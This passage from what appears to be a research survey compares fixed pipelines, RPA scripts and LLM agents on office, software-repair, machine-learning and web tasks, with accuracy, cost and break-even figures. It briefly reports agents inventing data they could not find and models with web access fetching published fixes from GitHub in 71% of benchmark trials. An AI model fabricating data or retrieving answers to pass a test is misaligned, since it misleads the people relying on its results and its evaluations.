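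The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the workflows. If a workflow takes $10,000 of staff time to build, the saving in running costs would repay that after about a million cases. If the accuracy gain is worth $4 a case, about 2,500 cases would be enough. A workflow for a rare task may never repay its cost, even if it is more accurate.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer faulty tool calls and work out more of the procedure on its own, which should help the agent more than the workflow.

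### Brief and detailed instructions

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) tested how much instructions affect an agent's performance. A GPT-4o agent worked in a simulated office with a document store, customer database, chat system and project tracker. It attempted 12 tasks that a wealth manager's assistant might do, such as calculating capital gains, reconciling the beneficiaries of a trust or arranging a meeting.

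Each task had a high-autonomy brief, which mostly described the desired result, and a low-autonomy brief, which specified the sources, method, output format and where to deliver the work. For the trust task, the low-autonomy brief listed five steps and included an instruction to read the copies of the files already on the agent's machine.

| | High-autonomy brief | Low-autonomy brief |
|---|---|---|
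| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
| Average steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.137 | $0.124 |

A checkpoint is a part of the task that a program can verify, such as a correct total or a file in the right folder. With the detailed briefs, the cost per completed task fell from $0.82 to $0.37, but these figures are based on only two and four completions, respectively.

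Both versions were agents, and the detailed briefs gave the model information as well as limits. With the shorter briefs, the model often ran into login pages or missing files, and it sometimes invented data it could not find. The detailed briefs solved much of that problem by giving the files' locations. On the three tasks that relied most on communication and coordination, the agent passed about 36% of checkpoints with either type of brief. It could do the calculations but often failed to send the message or update the tracker.

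A company could therefore write out the procedure for an agent without turning it into a pipeline. That would take some of the same analysis as building a workflow but less programming. The agent could still depart from the instructions, which could improve or worsen the results.

### Decisions within a document search

Autonomy can improve one decision in a process and worsen another. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) examines this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents before answering a question. The paper's fixed pipeline, called "enhanced" RAG, decides whether a question needs a search, rewrites the question, retrieves documents, reorders them by relevance and writes an answer. Its agent has one tool, the search, and decides whether to use it, how to word the query and whether to try again.

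| Decision | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to search, finance questions (F1) | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Whether to search, English grammar forum (F1) | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Whether to search, fact-checking (F1) | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| How to word the query, average of four datasets (NDCG) | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Which documents to put first, average of two datasets (NDCG) | 49.5 | 43.9 |

F1 penalises both missed searches and needless ones. NDCG is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Both scores range from 0 to 100 here.

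The agent was good at deciding whether to search when the subject had clear limits, as finance and grammar do. It needed no sample questions, whereas the pipeline's router relied on lists of suitable and unsuitable questions. The agent did much worse on this decision in fact-checking, where almost any statement might need checking. Its scores there imply that it skipped about half the searches it should have made, although the paper attributes the poor result to unnecessary searches.

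Most of the agent's advantage in rewriting queries came from general-knowledge questions, where it scored 51.7 and the pipeline scored 43.9. On the other three datasets, their scores differed by two points or less. A fixed rewriting rule seems nearly as good when the questions are similar to one another.

The agent could search again but did so in only about 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents it then found were the same as before. The pipeline ranked documents better, but it had a separate ranking model that the agent lacked, so this difference is due more to tools than to autonomy. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest adding the ranking model to the agent.

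The study tested the finished answers with four Qwen3 models of different sizes and had another language model grade them. On finance questions, the agent scored 58.4% with the smallest model, compared with 51.4% for the pipeline, but about three to four points lower than the pipeline with each of the larger models. The agent used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline on those questions and 3.6 times as many on the grammar forum, and took about one and a half times as long. With the larger models, finance users would therefore have paid more and waited longer for slightly worse answers. A pipeline that lets a model choose only whether to search and how to word the query could keep the agent's better decisions without the open-ended loop.

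### Tariff codes

Customs officials classify traded goods with numerical codes. The first six digits are international and the rest vary by country. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a workflow that follows this hierarchy in six fixed stages:

1. Extract the product's material, form and function from its description.
2. Retrieve about 40 possible four-digit headings.
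3. Narrow them to about ten.
4. Load the legal notes that apply to these and choose three.
5. Find the six-digit subheading.
6. Rank the final candidates and quote the rules that support each.

The test used HSCodeComp, a set of 632 products from an online marketplace. Using the Qwen3.6-plus model, the workflow's first choice of HS code was correct to four digits for 75.0% of products and to six digits for 64.2%.

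Zhang and colleagues did not run an agent themselves, so the baseline comes from an earlier study, *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which tested several agents on the same products. The best agent, built on GPT-5, scored 72.1% at four digits and 62.4% at six, so the workflow's lead at six digits is about 12 products. The agent also saw product photographs, and scored 59.8% without them. Because the two systems also used different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of a fixed order.

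The agent's searches also made little difference at six digits, where GPT-5 with the photographs but no tools scored 60.0%, only slightly below the agent. At ten digits, the agent scored 46.8% and GPT-5 without tools scored 29.3%, because looking things up matters much more for country-specific codes. The agent was still far from adequate at ten digits, where human experts scored 95.0%. Zhang and colleagues built their workflow for the Chinese tariff and did not test it on the ten-digit American codes.

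Yang and colleagues also gave the agents the decision rules that human experts follow. The best agent's ten-digit score fell from 46.8% to 43.8%, and another's rose from 41.3% to 43.0%. These mixed results are a reason not to read too much into Milsom's, because telling an agent where a file is may be much easier than getting it to apply a legal procedure.

Fixed stages make errors easier to locate. In 102 of the workflow's 158 mistakes at the four-digit level, the correct heading reached the fourth stage but was not ranked first. In another 35, the initial search missed it. A developer can work on either stage without changing the others.

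Some of the workflow's apparent errors may be faults in the test. With help from a language model, a customs expert reviewed the 226 products on which the workflow disagreed with the official six-digit answer. The expert judged the workflow's answer better supported in 96 cases and the official answer in 34, and found 83 cases debatable and 13 with faulty descriptions or labels. Zhang and colleagues put the corrected accuracy at about 85.8%, but counting the 96 and the 13 as correct gives 81.5%. The review did not cover the agent's answers, and a similar review might have raised the agent's accuracy as much.

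### Tests with newer models

*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) sets out a protocol that replaces a single agent with a workflow of several agents while keeping the model, tools, step limits and grading the same. Among tests of the newest models, those closest to business use match these conditions less tightly.

An agent's interface can greatly affect its success rate and cost. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents that used a prepared catalogue of tools, a web browser or a command line. On ServiceNow, a platform for managing office requests, agents with a catalogue of 83 tools completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks, partly because the tools did not allow some necessary actions. On ERPNext, a business-management system, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $6.49 per task through a browser and $0.72 through a command line, and was only modestly more accurate through the browser.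 These differences are larger than the average gap between agents and workflows in Kumar and colleagues' tests, so comparing a workflow with an agent that has a poorly chosen interface makes the workflow look better than it should.

In document extraction, newer agents reach the highest accuracy. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) tested ten configurations of coding agents, which write their own scripts to read a document, against eight configurations of commercial extraction services. The agents had no spending limit per page. Only five systems had no rival that was both cheaper and more accurate, and one of them was a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5. The best-performing tier of one service, LlamaExtract, found 92.7% of values by one measure at less than 40% of the per-page cost of the agent using OpenAI's Astra. The services are a useful baseline because a company could buy them instead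 of an agent, but they are not purely fixed pipelines, and some are labelled "agentic".

The choice of test cases can reverse a result. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) compared a single agent with a workflow of several agents, both using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. The single agent scored higher on questions about long documents (48.0% to 40.5%) and financial documents (38.0% to 33.0%). The researchers then used their own system to make the long-document test harder, and the workflow scored 51.6% to the single agent's 12.3%. They wanted tasks that a single agent could not already solve, so the second result shows that such tasks exist but not how often they come up in office work.

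*Priced, not passed* (2026) came closest to the net-gain formula because it priced mistakes in a simulated accounting audit at the legal penalties they would cause. Frontier agents beat trivial baselines but not a rules engine. In a later round, the researchers added four rules to a pipeline that read scanned documents, and its losses fell below the best agent's at every level of scan quality in that set. A pipeline without an agent loop was the cheapest system in every condition that included an agent except one, where the agent's advantage was due to a date format that the rules did not cover.

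The researchers do not call any of these results confirmatory. In the first round, the files accidentally revealed information about the planted errors. The rules may also have done well partly because the program that generated the test cases followed similar logic. Real accounts contain errors of meaning that no existing rule describes, and we don't yet know whether an agent finds enough of those to justify its cost.

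## Controlled tests on software and machine learning work

Kumar and colleagues' hand-built workflows beat an agent on most business and reasoning tasks. In software repair, a fixed pipeline also did well at first, but agents now hold the top scores. Better agents and better models both contributed to that change, and the published scores only partly separate their effects.

### Agentless and SWE-agent

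SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A system receives one of these reports or requests along with the Python project's code, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-problem version that leaves out problems with unclear descriptions or broken tests.

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a bug-fixing pipeline with three fixed stages. The first stage locates the fault. The program sends the model the bug report and a list of the project's files, and the model names the most suspicious ones. A text-similarity search adds a few more. The model then reads an outline of those files, picks the parts that look relevant, reads them in full and chooses where to edit. In the repair stage, the model writes several candidate patches. In the validation stage, the program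 tests the candidates with the project's existing tests and a new one the model wrote to reproduce the bug, then submits the highest-ranked patch.

The model in Agentless never decides what happens next. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless therefore cannot reconsider where the fault is if every patch fails.

SWE-agent, from the same year, gives the model commands for reading files, editing them and running programs, and lets it choose the order. Xia and colleagues thought the models of the time handled this freedom poorly. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, a single wrong step could cause errors in all the later ones, and developers struggled to find the mistake. Their system, Agentless, fixed 96 problems on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset, which was the most of any open-source system at the time, at about $0.70 per problem.

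Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, collected later scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Agentless | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | SWE-agent 23.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | SWE-agent with added tools 49.0%, OpenHands 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No score listed | mini-SWE-agent 76.8%, OpenHands 77.6% |

The agent that reached 76.8%, mini-SWE-agent, is about as simple as an agent can be. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly 100 lines of code with one loop and one tool, a command line.

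The model also changed between the 38.8% and 76.8% results, so the rise does not measure what autonomy adds. mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a newer model raised that by 24 points with little change in the agent's design. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model in the table that allows a close comparison, OpenHands beat Agentless by only 11 problems out of 500. PatchPilot, which Guo and colleagues class as a more structured workflow, did slightly better than both, at 53.6%.

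Even the 2024 gap may be due more to SWE-agent than to agents in general. AutoCodeRover scored 38.4% with GPT-4o, solving two fewer problems than Agentless. Xia and colleagues call AutoCodeRover an agent, while Guo and colleagues group it with the structured workflows.

Guo and colleagues list no Agentless score with a model newer than DeepSeek V3, so their table does not show how well Agentless would do with Opus 4.5. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a simplified version of Agentless to train and test a model, partly because a simpler search for the fault left the model more capacity for the repair.

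SWE-bench Verified has also lost its value as a test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI reached this conclusion in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of 391 problems, which leaves little room to distinguish between designs. In their early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials, so they discarded those runs and cut off the network. Scores from different years can therefore differ because of the model, the amount of reasoning allowed and access to the answers, as well as the design.

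### Harnesses and stronger models

In software repair, the harness generally matters less as models improve, as we would expect if stronger models need less help. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenHands, a full-featured harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Guo and colleagues' table, OpenHands leads by 5.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.8 with Opus 4.5.

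A lead of 0.8 points could easily be chance. Liu and Han cite an earlier experiment in which ten runs of the same agent differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest problems, switching harnesses changed the result on about 13% of problems, and so did rerunning the same harness. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

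There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The model's responses often hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems. Costs also depended on which harness was paired with which model. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

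The simple loop also did well on a newer test, *SWE-Serve* (2026), which covers 53 engineering tasks on the software that runs AI models for users. mini-SWE-agent completed 75.5% of the tasks with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The models did no better in their makers' own harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 73.6% in Codex, and Opus 5 completed 69.8% in Claude Code.

All these harnesses run agents, so the results concern how much structure to put around an agent, not whether to use one. They suggest that an organisation can test an agent on coding work with a simple harness without putting the agent at much of a disadvantage, provided someone checks for faults such as cut-off responses.

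The pattern reverses on more open-ended work. Hu and colleagues tested ten models on three kinds of task. When the task was to write a whole software project, only the stronger models reliably used a fuller harness. They also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Specialised file tools and helper agents with narrow jobs gave the steadiest gains, while general-purpose helpers and automatic shortening of the history could make results worse. The full set of additions raised scores by 7.4 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

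Other comparisons have found larger differences. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with three models and found that success and cost varied substantially between harnesses for the same model. Guo and colleagues examined scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, for 20 models that each had results from at least three harnesses. The typical gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points. Those scores come from public submissions with different prompts and budgets, so they are weaker evidence than Liu and Han's repeated runs.

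### One long session against imposed structure

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) held the model, hardware and time fixed and varied how much the model controlled. Their main tasks come from MLE-bench, a set of past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The tasks include predicting taxi fares and detecting eye disease in photographs. A system earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough against the human competitors.

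The researchers began with a chat-only procedure. A program gives the model the task and a summary of the data, the model replies with a complete script, and the program runs it. If the script fails, the program sends the error back and prompts the model for a corrected version. This is an LLM workflow because the program controls what happens after each reply.

They compared it with a coding session, in which the model could open files, inspect the data, run small experiments and fix errors in any order before one full training run. Both had six hours. Moving to the coding session gave the largest improvement in the study. The gain was greatest for the strong models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, but the smaller Gemma 4 also benefited.

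This step gives the model two things at once, direct access to a working environment and the choice of when to use it. The chat-only program already ran the model's code, so the improvement cannot come from running code alone. Much of the improvement probably comes from letting the model look at the data and test an idea before committing to a full solution.

Next, the researchers linked coding sessions for 24 hours, with a program choosing which earlier solution each new session should improve. One rule always chose the latest solution, and another chose the best. A third balanced the best solutions against ones that had received little attention, and a fourth started afresh every time. With GLM 5.2, no rule was significantly better than any other.

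They then removed the rules and let a single session run for 24 hours, with a short reminder to continue whenever the model stopped. This free session earned medals at a rate of 59.4% (95% interval 54.8% to 63.9%), which was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than the search rules achieved. It typically built one complete solution and spent the rest of the time refining it, reusing its code and its way of checking results. That consistency probably helped it choose what to submit. It lost 1.9 percentile points by submitting something other than its best attempt, compared with 6.8 for the rule that always started afresh.

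Adding more agents did not help. On 14 competitions of medium difficulty, a single session had a medal rate of 55.7%. The rate was 45.2% when the researchers encouraged it to delegate work, 52.4% with three sessions in parallel on the same machine, and 33.3% when those three could also send each other messages. Only the drop to 33.3% is statistically significant.

Finally, Brilliantov and colleagues compared the free session with four published harnesses on 30 competitions. They tested 17 pairings of model and harness. Four of these pair the free session with each of four models, which leaves 13 direct comparisons. The table gives medal rates in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets.

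| Model | Free session | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 (55.6–64.4) | 60.0 (56.7–63.3) | 52.2 (46.7–57.8) | 50.0 (46.7–54.4) | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 (58.3–66.7) | 45.8 (41.7–50.0) | 47.1 (42.3–52.2) | 39.2 (35.0–42.5) | 24.4 (18.9–30.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 (37.8–51.1) | 50.0 (45.6–54.4) | 45.6 (40.0–51.1) | 26.7 (21.1–32.2) | 34.4 (28.9–40.0) |
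| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 (14.4–21.1) | – | 20.0 (15.6–24.4) | 22.2 (17.8–26.7) | – |

The free session earned significantly more medals in seven of the 13 comparisons, and the other six showed no significant difference. Arbor's 5.6-point lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, could be due to chance. A possible exception is Gemma 4 31B, with which MLEvolve placed significantly higher against the human competitors, by 10.5 percentile points, although its 4.4-point lead in medal rate could also be due to chance.

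MLEvolve is the most useful comparison for judging autonomy because it is the closest of the four harnesses to a fixed pipeline. A program manages a tree of candidate solutions and sends the model separate requests to write or improve code. The other three harnesses, like the free session, let the model work through tools over many steps, so they are agents with extra structure. The free session beat MLEvolve by 10 points with Kimi K3, 23 with GLM 5.2 and 18 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but did not beat it with Gemma. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the results fit the idea that an imposed procedure helps weak models and holds back strong ones.

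The free session was the researchers' own system, and they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. They tried to limit this advantage by repairing faults in the other harnesses and testing alternative settings. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, having the model reason for less time before each reply raised MLEvolve's medal rate on ten competitions from zero to 25%, and they used that setting in the main comparison. The intervals show how much results vary when a system repeats the same competitions, but not how they might change on different ones.

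The free session's advantage was smaller on NatureBench, which tests whether systems can beat published scientific results. It succeeded on 21.7% of 40 tasks with GLM 5.2 and 26.7% with Kimi K3, compared with 17.5% and 27.1% for AiScientist. MLEvolve reached 10.8% and 11.7%, though it requested fewer scores per run, and the benchmark counts the best score from each run.

The systems had the same amount of time but different budgets. With GLM 5.2, the free session used about $12.12 of model use per run and AiScientist $1.95, mainly because a long session keeps resending its history. Renting the hardware for 24 hours adds $24 to $85 for either system, so the free session's total cost was 12% to 39% higher than AiScientist's.

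The free session still had two support tools. One ran long jobs in the background, and the other showed the remaining time and the load on the hardware. Removing the first made no significant difference, but removing both reduced the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%, which suggests that a model managing its own work needs to see how much time is left.

### Research questions and scientific code

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reached a less favourable result for free agents. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested three designs with five models. The first was the simple reason-and-act loop, and the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools and then carried it out. None of the three is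 a fixed pipeline, because even in the third the model chose its tool calls while following the plan.

The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst design, in percentage points. It leaves out attempts affected by a software fault at one provider.

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
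| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the gap shrinks with model strength on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Opus answered 84% of the harder questions correctly with the planner, actor and rater, and 56% with the simple loop. The three-part design beat the loop by 19 to 28 points across the three Claude models, but its advantage with Gemini and GPT-5.5 was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini scored highest, at 86%, when it planned first, and that was also the cheapest combination per correct answer.

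On the harder questions, the loop made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about nine and six for the two structured designs. When a tool returned an error, the loop still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% with the rater and 51% with the plan.

These results do not show that freedom caused the loop's problems, because the loop had to operate a web browser while the structured designs had a search tool and a text editor, as Starace acknowledges. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning in every test. A separate planning stage may have made up for the missing reasoning, which could help explain why structure helped more here than in Brilliantov and colleagues' tests.

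Two harnesses can also have the same score but succeed on different tasks. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, used an updated version of CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers by running the original code. With Opus 4.5, the harnesses CORE-Agent and OpenCode each solved 32 of 39 tasks, including six that the other did not. Choosing the best of these two and a third harness, Claude Code, for each task with hindsight would have solved all 39.

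Some of that disagreement may be chance. Liu and Han found that repeating a run also changes which problems an agent solves, and Nadgir and colleagues repeated runs only with a different harness. But chance probably doesn't explain their largest difference, where GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent solved every task.

The run records suggest why. GPT-5.4 relied on reading numbers from images of charts in 56% of cases in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex. Across all harnesses, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they made a targeted repair to the original code and 68% when they rewrote it from scratch. Codex agents chose the targeted repair much more often. A harness can therefore change a model's strategy even when it leaves every decision to the model, so a company's test of a model in one harness may not show how it will do in another.

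### Why these tasks suit free agents

Programmers cannot list the steps of most repairs in advance. Xia and colleagues could build Agentless as a three-stage pipeline because every repair involves finding a fault, changing the code and checking the change, but the useful work happens within those stages. For example, a failed test may show that the fault is in another file, and the sensible next step is to open that file. Agentless cannot do this after it has chosen where to edit.

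Tests also provide fast and fairly reliable feedback. Guo and colleagues point out that this can help pipelines too. Their pipeline, Agentless, runs tests to choose among finished patches, while an agent can read the error from a failed test and change its approach. This helps more when the model understands the error, which may be why agents gained so much as models improved.

Mistakes do little harm in a sandbox, a closed environment where code can run without affecting anything else. A failed training run on MLE-bench wastes some computing time, and the agent can try again. In the formula for net gain, the loss from an error and the damage from an attack are both close to zero during such attempts, so the agent can be wrong often as long as it can recognise a good result at the end. Conditions are similar when an agent translates a large program into another language, because developers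 can compare the new program with the old one. In an accounts department, however, the first payment to the wrong supplier is a real loss.

This does not mean a company should replace its scripts with free agents. MLEvolve's search tree is a general method for exploring possible solutions, and a strong model can often explore well without it. But a business script contains the company's own rules, such as which discounts apply and who must approve a large payment. A model cannot discover those rules by experiment, and the company may need it to follow them even when another route looks better.

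The free session's $12 of model time is reasonable for a day of machine learning work, but at $12 per case, an office with 10,000 cases a month would pay $120,000 a month. Stronger models may explain part of the difference from Kumar and colleagues' results, but none of the software studies compared a current model following a fixed business procedure with the same model working freely on the same cases.

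## Scripted robots, browser agents and scripts written by models

A common argument for using agents in office work is that a redesigned web page can break an RPA script, whereas an agent can read the new page and carry on. An agent might therefore save enough on repairs to justify its use, even if it costs more and makes more mistakes when pages haven't changed. Researchers have begun to compare scripts and agents on the same work, though mostly on pages that stay the same. Models can also write the scripts, which makes repairs cheaper and so weakens the argument for agents.

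### A clinic's breast-imaging reports

A breast specialist in southern Brazil used to collect her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports by hand. For each patient, she logged in to a laboratory's web portal, searched for the name, found the right exams and saved each report as a PDF. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz and colleagues automated the job twice, once with an RPA script and once with an agent.

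The script used Playwright, a library for controlling a web browser from code. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap Google model, and operated the portal through browser-use, an open-source library that lets a model click and type. Both systems processed the same 69 patients twice, seven days apart. In each round, the portal held 71 reports to fetch and 157 items to leave alone, including surgical letters with names similar to those of the exams.

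The agent had less freedom than most. An ordinary program gave it one patient at a time, and its instructions listed the steps in order. It used the same code as the script to filter exams by date and keyword, and called a ready-made tool to save each report. The model mainly chose how to navigate the portal.

| Both rounds combined | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports fetched, of 142 | 142 | 137 |
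| Wrong items fetched, of 314 | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Recall, first round | 100% | 92.96% |
| Recall, second round | 100% | 100% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Recall is the share of the required reports that a system fetched. The agent missed five required reports in the first round and none in the second. The published figures imply that it made 12 wrong decisions of all kinds in the first round and four in the second, while the script made two in one round and three in the other. A test of the second round alone would have made the agent look almost as accurate as the script. Schulz and colleagues could not explain why the agent improved, since the patients, the rules and the portal's layout were the same both times. They also report that both systems downloaded every report for all 65 patients registered with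 the laboratory, which seems to conflict with the five the agent missed.

The script's mistakes were easier to explain. On pages with several frames (separately loaded panes), it sometimes read the largest frame instead of the one holding the report, or read a frame before it had finished loading. After the researchers corrected how the script handled frames, these errors did not recur in later tests, so the published accuracy probably understates that of the repaired script.

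At these speeds, the script processes all 69 patients in about 18 minutes and the agent in about four hours, which matters little if the job runs overnight. The difference in running cost, 15.7 cents per report, is also small compared with the likely cost of mistakes. The agent made 11 more wrong decisions than the script over 142 required reports, so its extra mistakes outweigh the difference in running cost once a wrong decision costs more than about $2.

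A larger model might have made fewer mistakes, probably at a higher price. The study also covered only one portal, whose layout never changed, so it did not test adaptability, which is supposed to justify using an agent.

### Upkeep and the break-even point

Suppose a layout change stops the script and a developer charges $500 to repair it. The agent costs $0.157 more per report than the script, so $500 would cover its extra running cost for about 3,200 reports. If more than 3,200 reports are produced between layout changes, the script is cheaper, even with repairs.

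A practice that fetches 71 reports a month would take nearly four years to reach the break-even point of 3,200. If the portal changes once a year, the agent costs this practice about $134 a year more to run than the script but saves it a $500 repair. A hospital group that fetches 10,000 reports a month breaks even in about ten days, so the script is cheaper unless the portal changes several times a month.

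The agent's extra mistakes shift the balance towards the script:

Reports between changes at break-even = repair cost ÷ (extra running cost per report + extra mistakes per report × cost of a mistake)

In the clinic, the agent made about 0.077 extra mistakes per report. The table shows how many reports there must be between layout changes for the script to be cheaper.

| Cost of one repair | Mistakes cost nothing | Mistakes cost $5 each | Mistakes cost $50 each |
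|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 637 | 184 | 25 |
| $500 | 3,185 | 919 | 124 |
| $2,000 | 12,739 | 3,674 | 496 |

If mistakes cost $5 each, the small practice roughly breaks even with one change a year. At $50 each, it would pay more than $3,400 a year in extra running costs and mistakes to avoid a $500 repair.

The cost of a repair should include any damage the script does before someone notices it has failed. *UFO2* (2025), which presents an agent system for desktop software, warns that reordering buttons or relabelling a menu can break a script silently. The script may then save the wrong document for weeks, whereas if it had stopped with an error, a person would have had to fetch the reports.

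The calculation also assumes that the agent keeps working after every change without repair. The clinic's agent might have needed repairs, because its tool for saving reports relies on finding particular text on the page. A redesign could break that tool even if the model can navigate the new portal.

### UiPath against a Claude agent

Automating a task with an agent can take less development effort than scripting it, even when pages never change. In an earlier comparison, *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) measured this effort. They built scripts in UiPath, a commercial RPA product, and gave the same jobs to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's computer-use tool, which lets a model read screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard.

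The three jobs come from a public website of RPA exercises. The first is to copy data from a spreadsheet into a web form that rearranges its fields every round. The second is to watch a fictional share price and report when it falls below $70. The third is to read four invoices in two layouts and write their details to a file.

| | Changing form | Share price | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script: successful runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
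| Agent: successful runs | 0 of 1 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Script: average time | 140 s | 54 s | 20 s |
| Agent: average time | – | 110 s | 203 s |
| Script: development time | 40 min | 38 min | 240 min |
| Agent: development time | – | 10 min | 15 min |

The script was clearly faster. It also succeeded more often, but with ten runs each, even the gap between ten and six successes could be due to chance (p = 0.087). In the failed invoice runs, the agent typically opened LibreOffice, an office program it did not need, and lost track of the task.

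Each development time comes from one attempt by one developer, who was still learning how to extract text from images. The 240 minutes for the invoices include an hour of study and an hour spent correcting a formatting error. Following a video tutorial for the same exercise takes about an hour. The agent received a complete list of steps because it often froze when given simpler instructions, so someone still had to know the procedure but could write it in plain language.

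An invoice run cost about $0.28 with the agent. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, the 225 minutes saved are worth $225, which covers about 800 runs. But four in ten runs failed. If a person has to redo each failed run for $8, the saving covers only about 65 runs, or about 13 if the developer needs one hour instead of four. Průcha and colleagues suggest using agents for small, infrequent jobs, and these figures support that if the jobs are rare enough.

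The tool was in public beta, and its makers did not recommend it for production use. Many of the failures came from freezes and lost sessions, so a late-2026 agent would probably do better, though it would also cost a different amount. The saving in development time might shrink if a model helped write the script.

### Tests in which the page changes

The changing form is the closest thing to a test of adaptability in these two comparisons, and the script passed it every time. But the developer knew in advance that the fields would move, and only their positions changed. A script can handle this by finding each field by its label. The agent found the right fields before it froze, so its single failed run is weak evidence of how it handles changing layouts.

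In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) studied larger changes by building an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of web design. The content and the 231 goals stayed the same across versions, but the search box might move to the bottom of the page, a table of contents might disappear or an advertisement might pop up.

Among the open-source agents tested, those that relied on screenshots were more vulnerable to the changes than those that read a page's text and structure. But the latter became brittle after further training on a single version of a site. When Ishmam and Marino used a new method to train small models on several versions, the success rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen-3 4B and from 0.7% to 27.0% for Llama-3.1 8B. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but the results show that agents do not adapt to new layouts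 automatically.

To produce the training examples, people refined a plan for each goal while looking at only one version of the site. Another agent then followed the plans on every version and completed 757 of 768 tasks. The agent also had the expected answers, so this figure does not measure ordinary accuracy. Still, the result suggests that a high-level plan can still work after a site is redesigned if a model works out the individual clicks.

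*WebPageBench* (2026) offers a way to measure sensitivity to smaller changes. It turns 25 web tasks into 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control. The instructions and success conditions stay the same, so any consistent difference in success must come from that control. A company could create similar variants of a copy of its own portal and run a script and an agent on each. This would show how often a change breaks each system, which is the missing part of the break-even calculation.

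### Compiling a procedure once

An organisation can have a model work out a procedure once and run the result as ordinary code, instead of having the model navigate the same page thousands of times. Researchers call this compiling, after compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes two possible forms of the result, a conventional program and a list of software calls whose inputs, order and branches the model specifies in advance. During a run, new data can fill in values and select a branch but cannot add a step, so the result is a fixed pipeline even though a model wrote it. A step may still call a model, for example to summarise a message.

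This differs from the planners discussed earlier, which write a new plan for every case. If one program serves all cases, a person can test and correct it before use, and the cost of writing it is spread over every later run.

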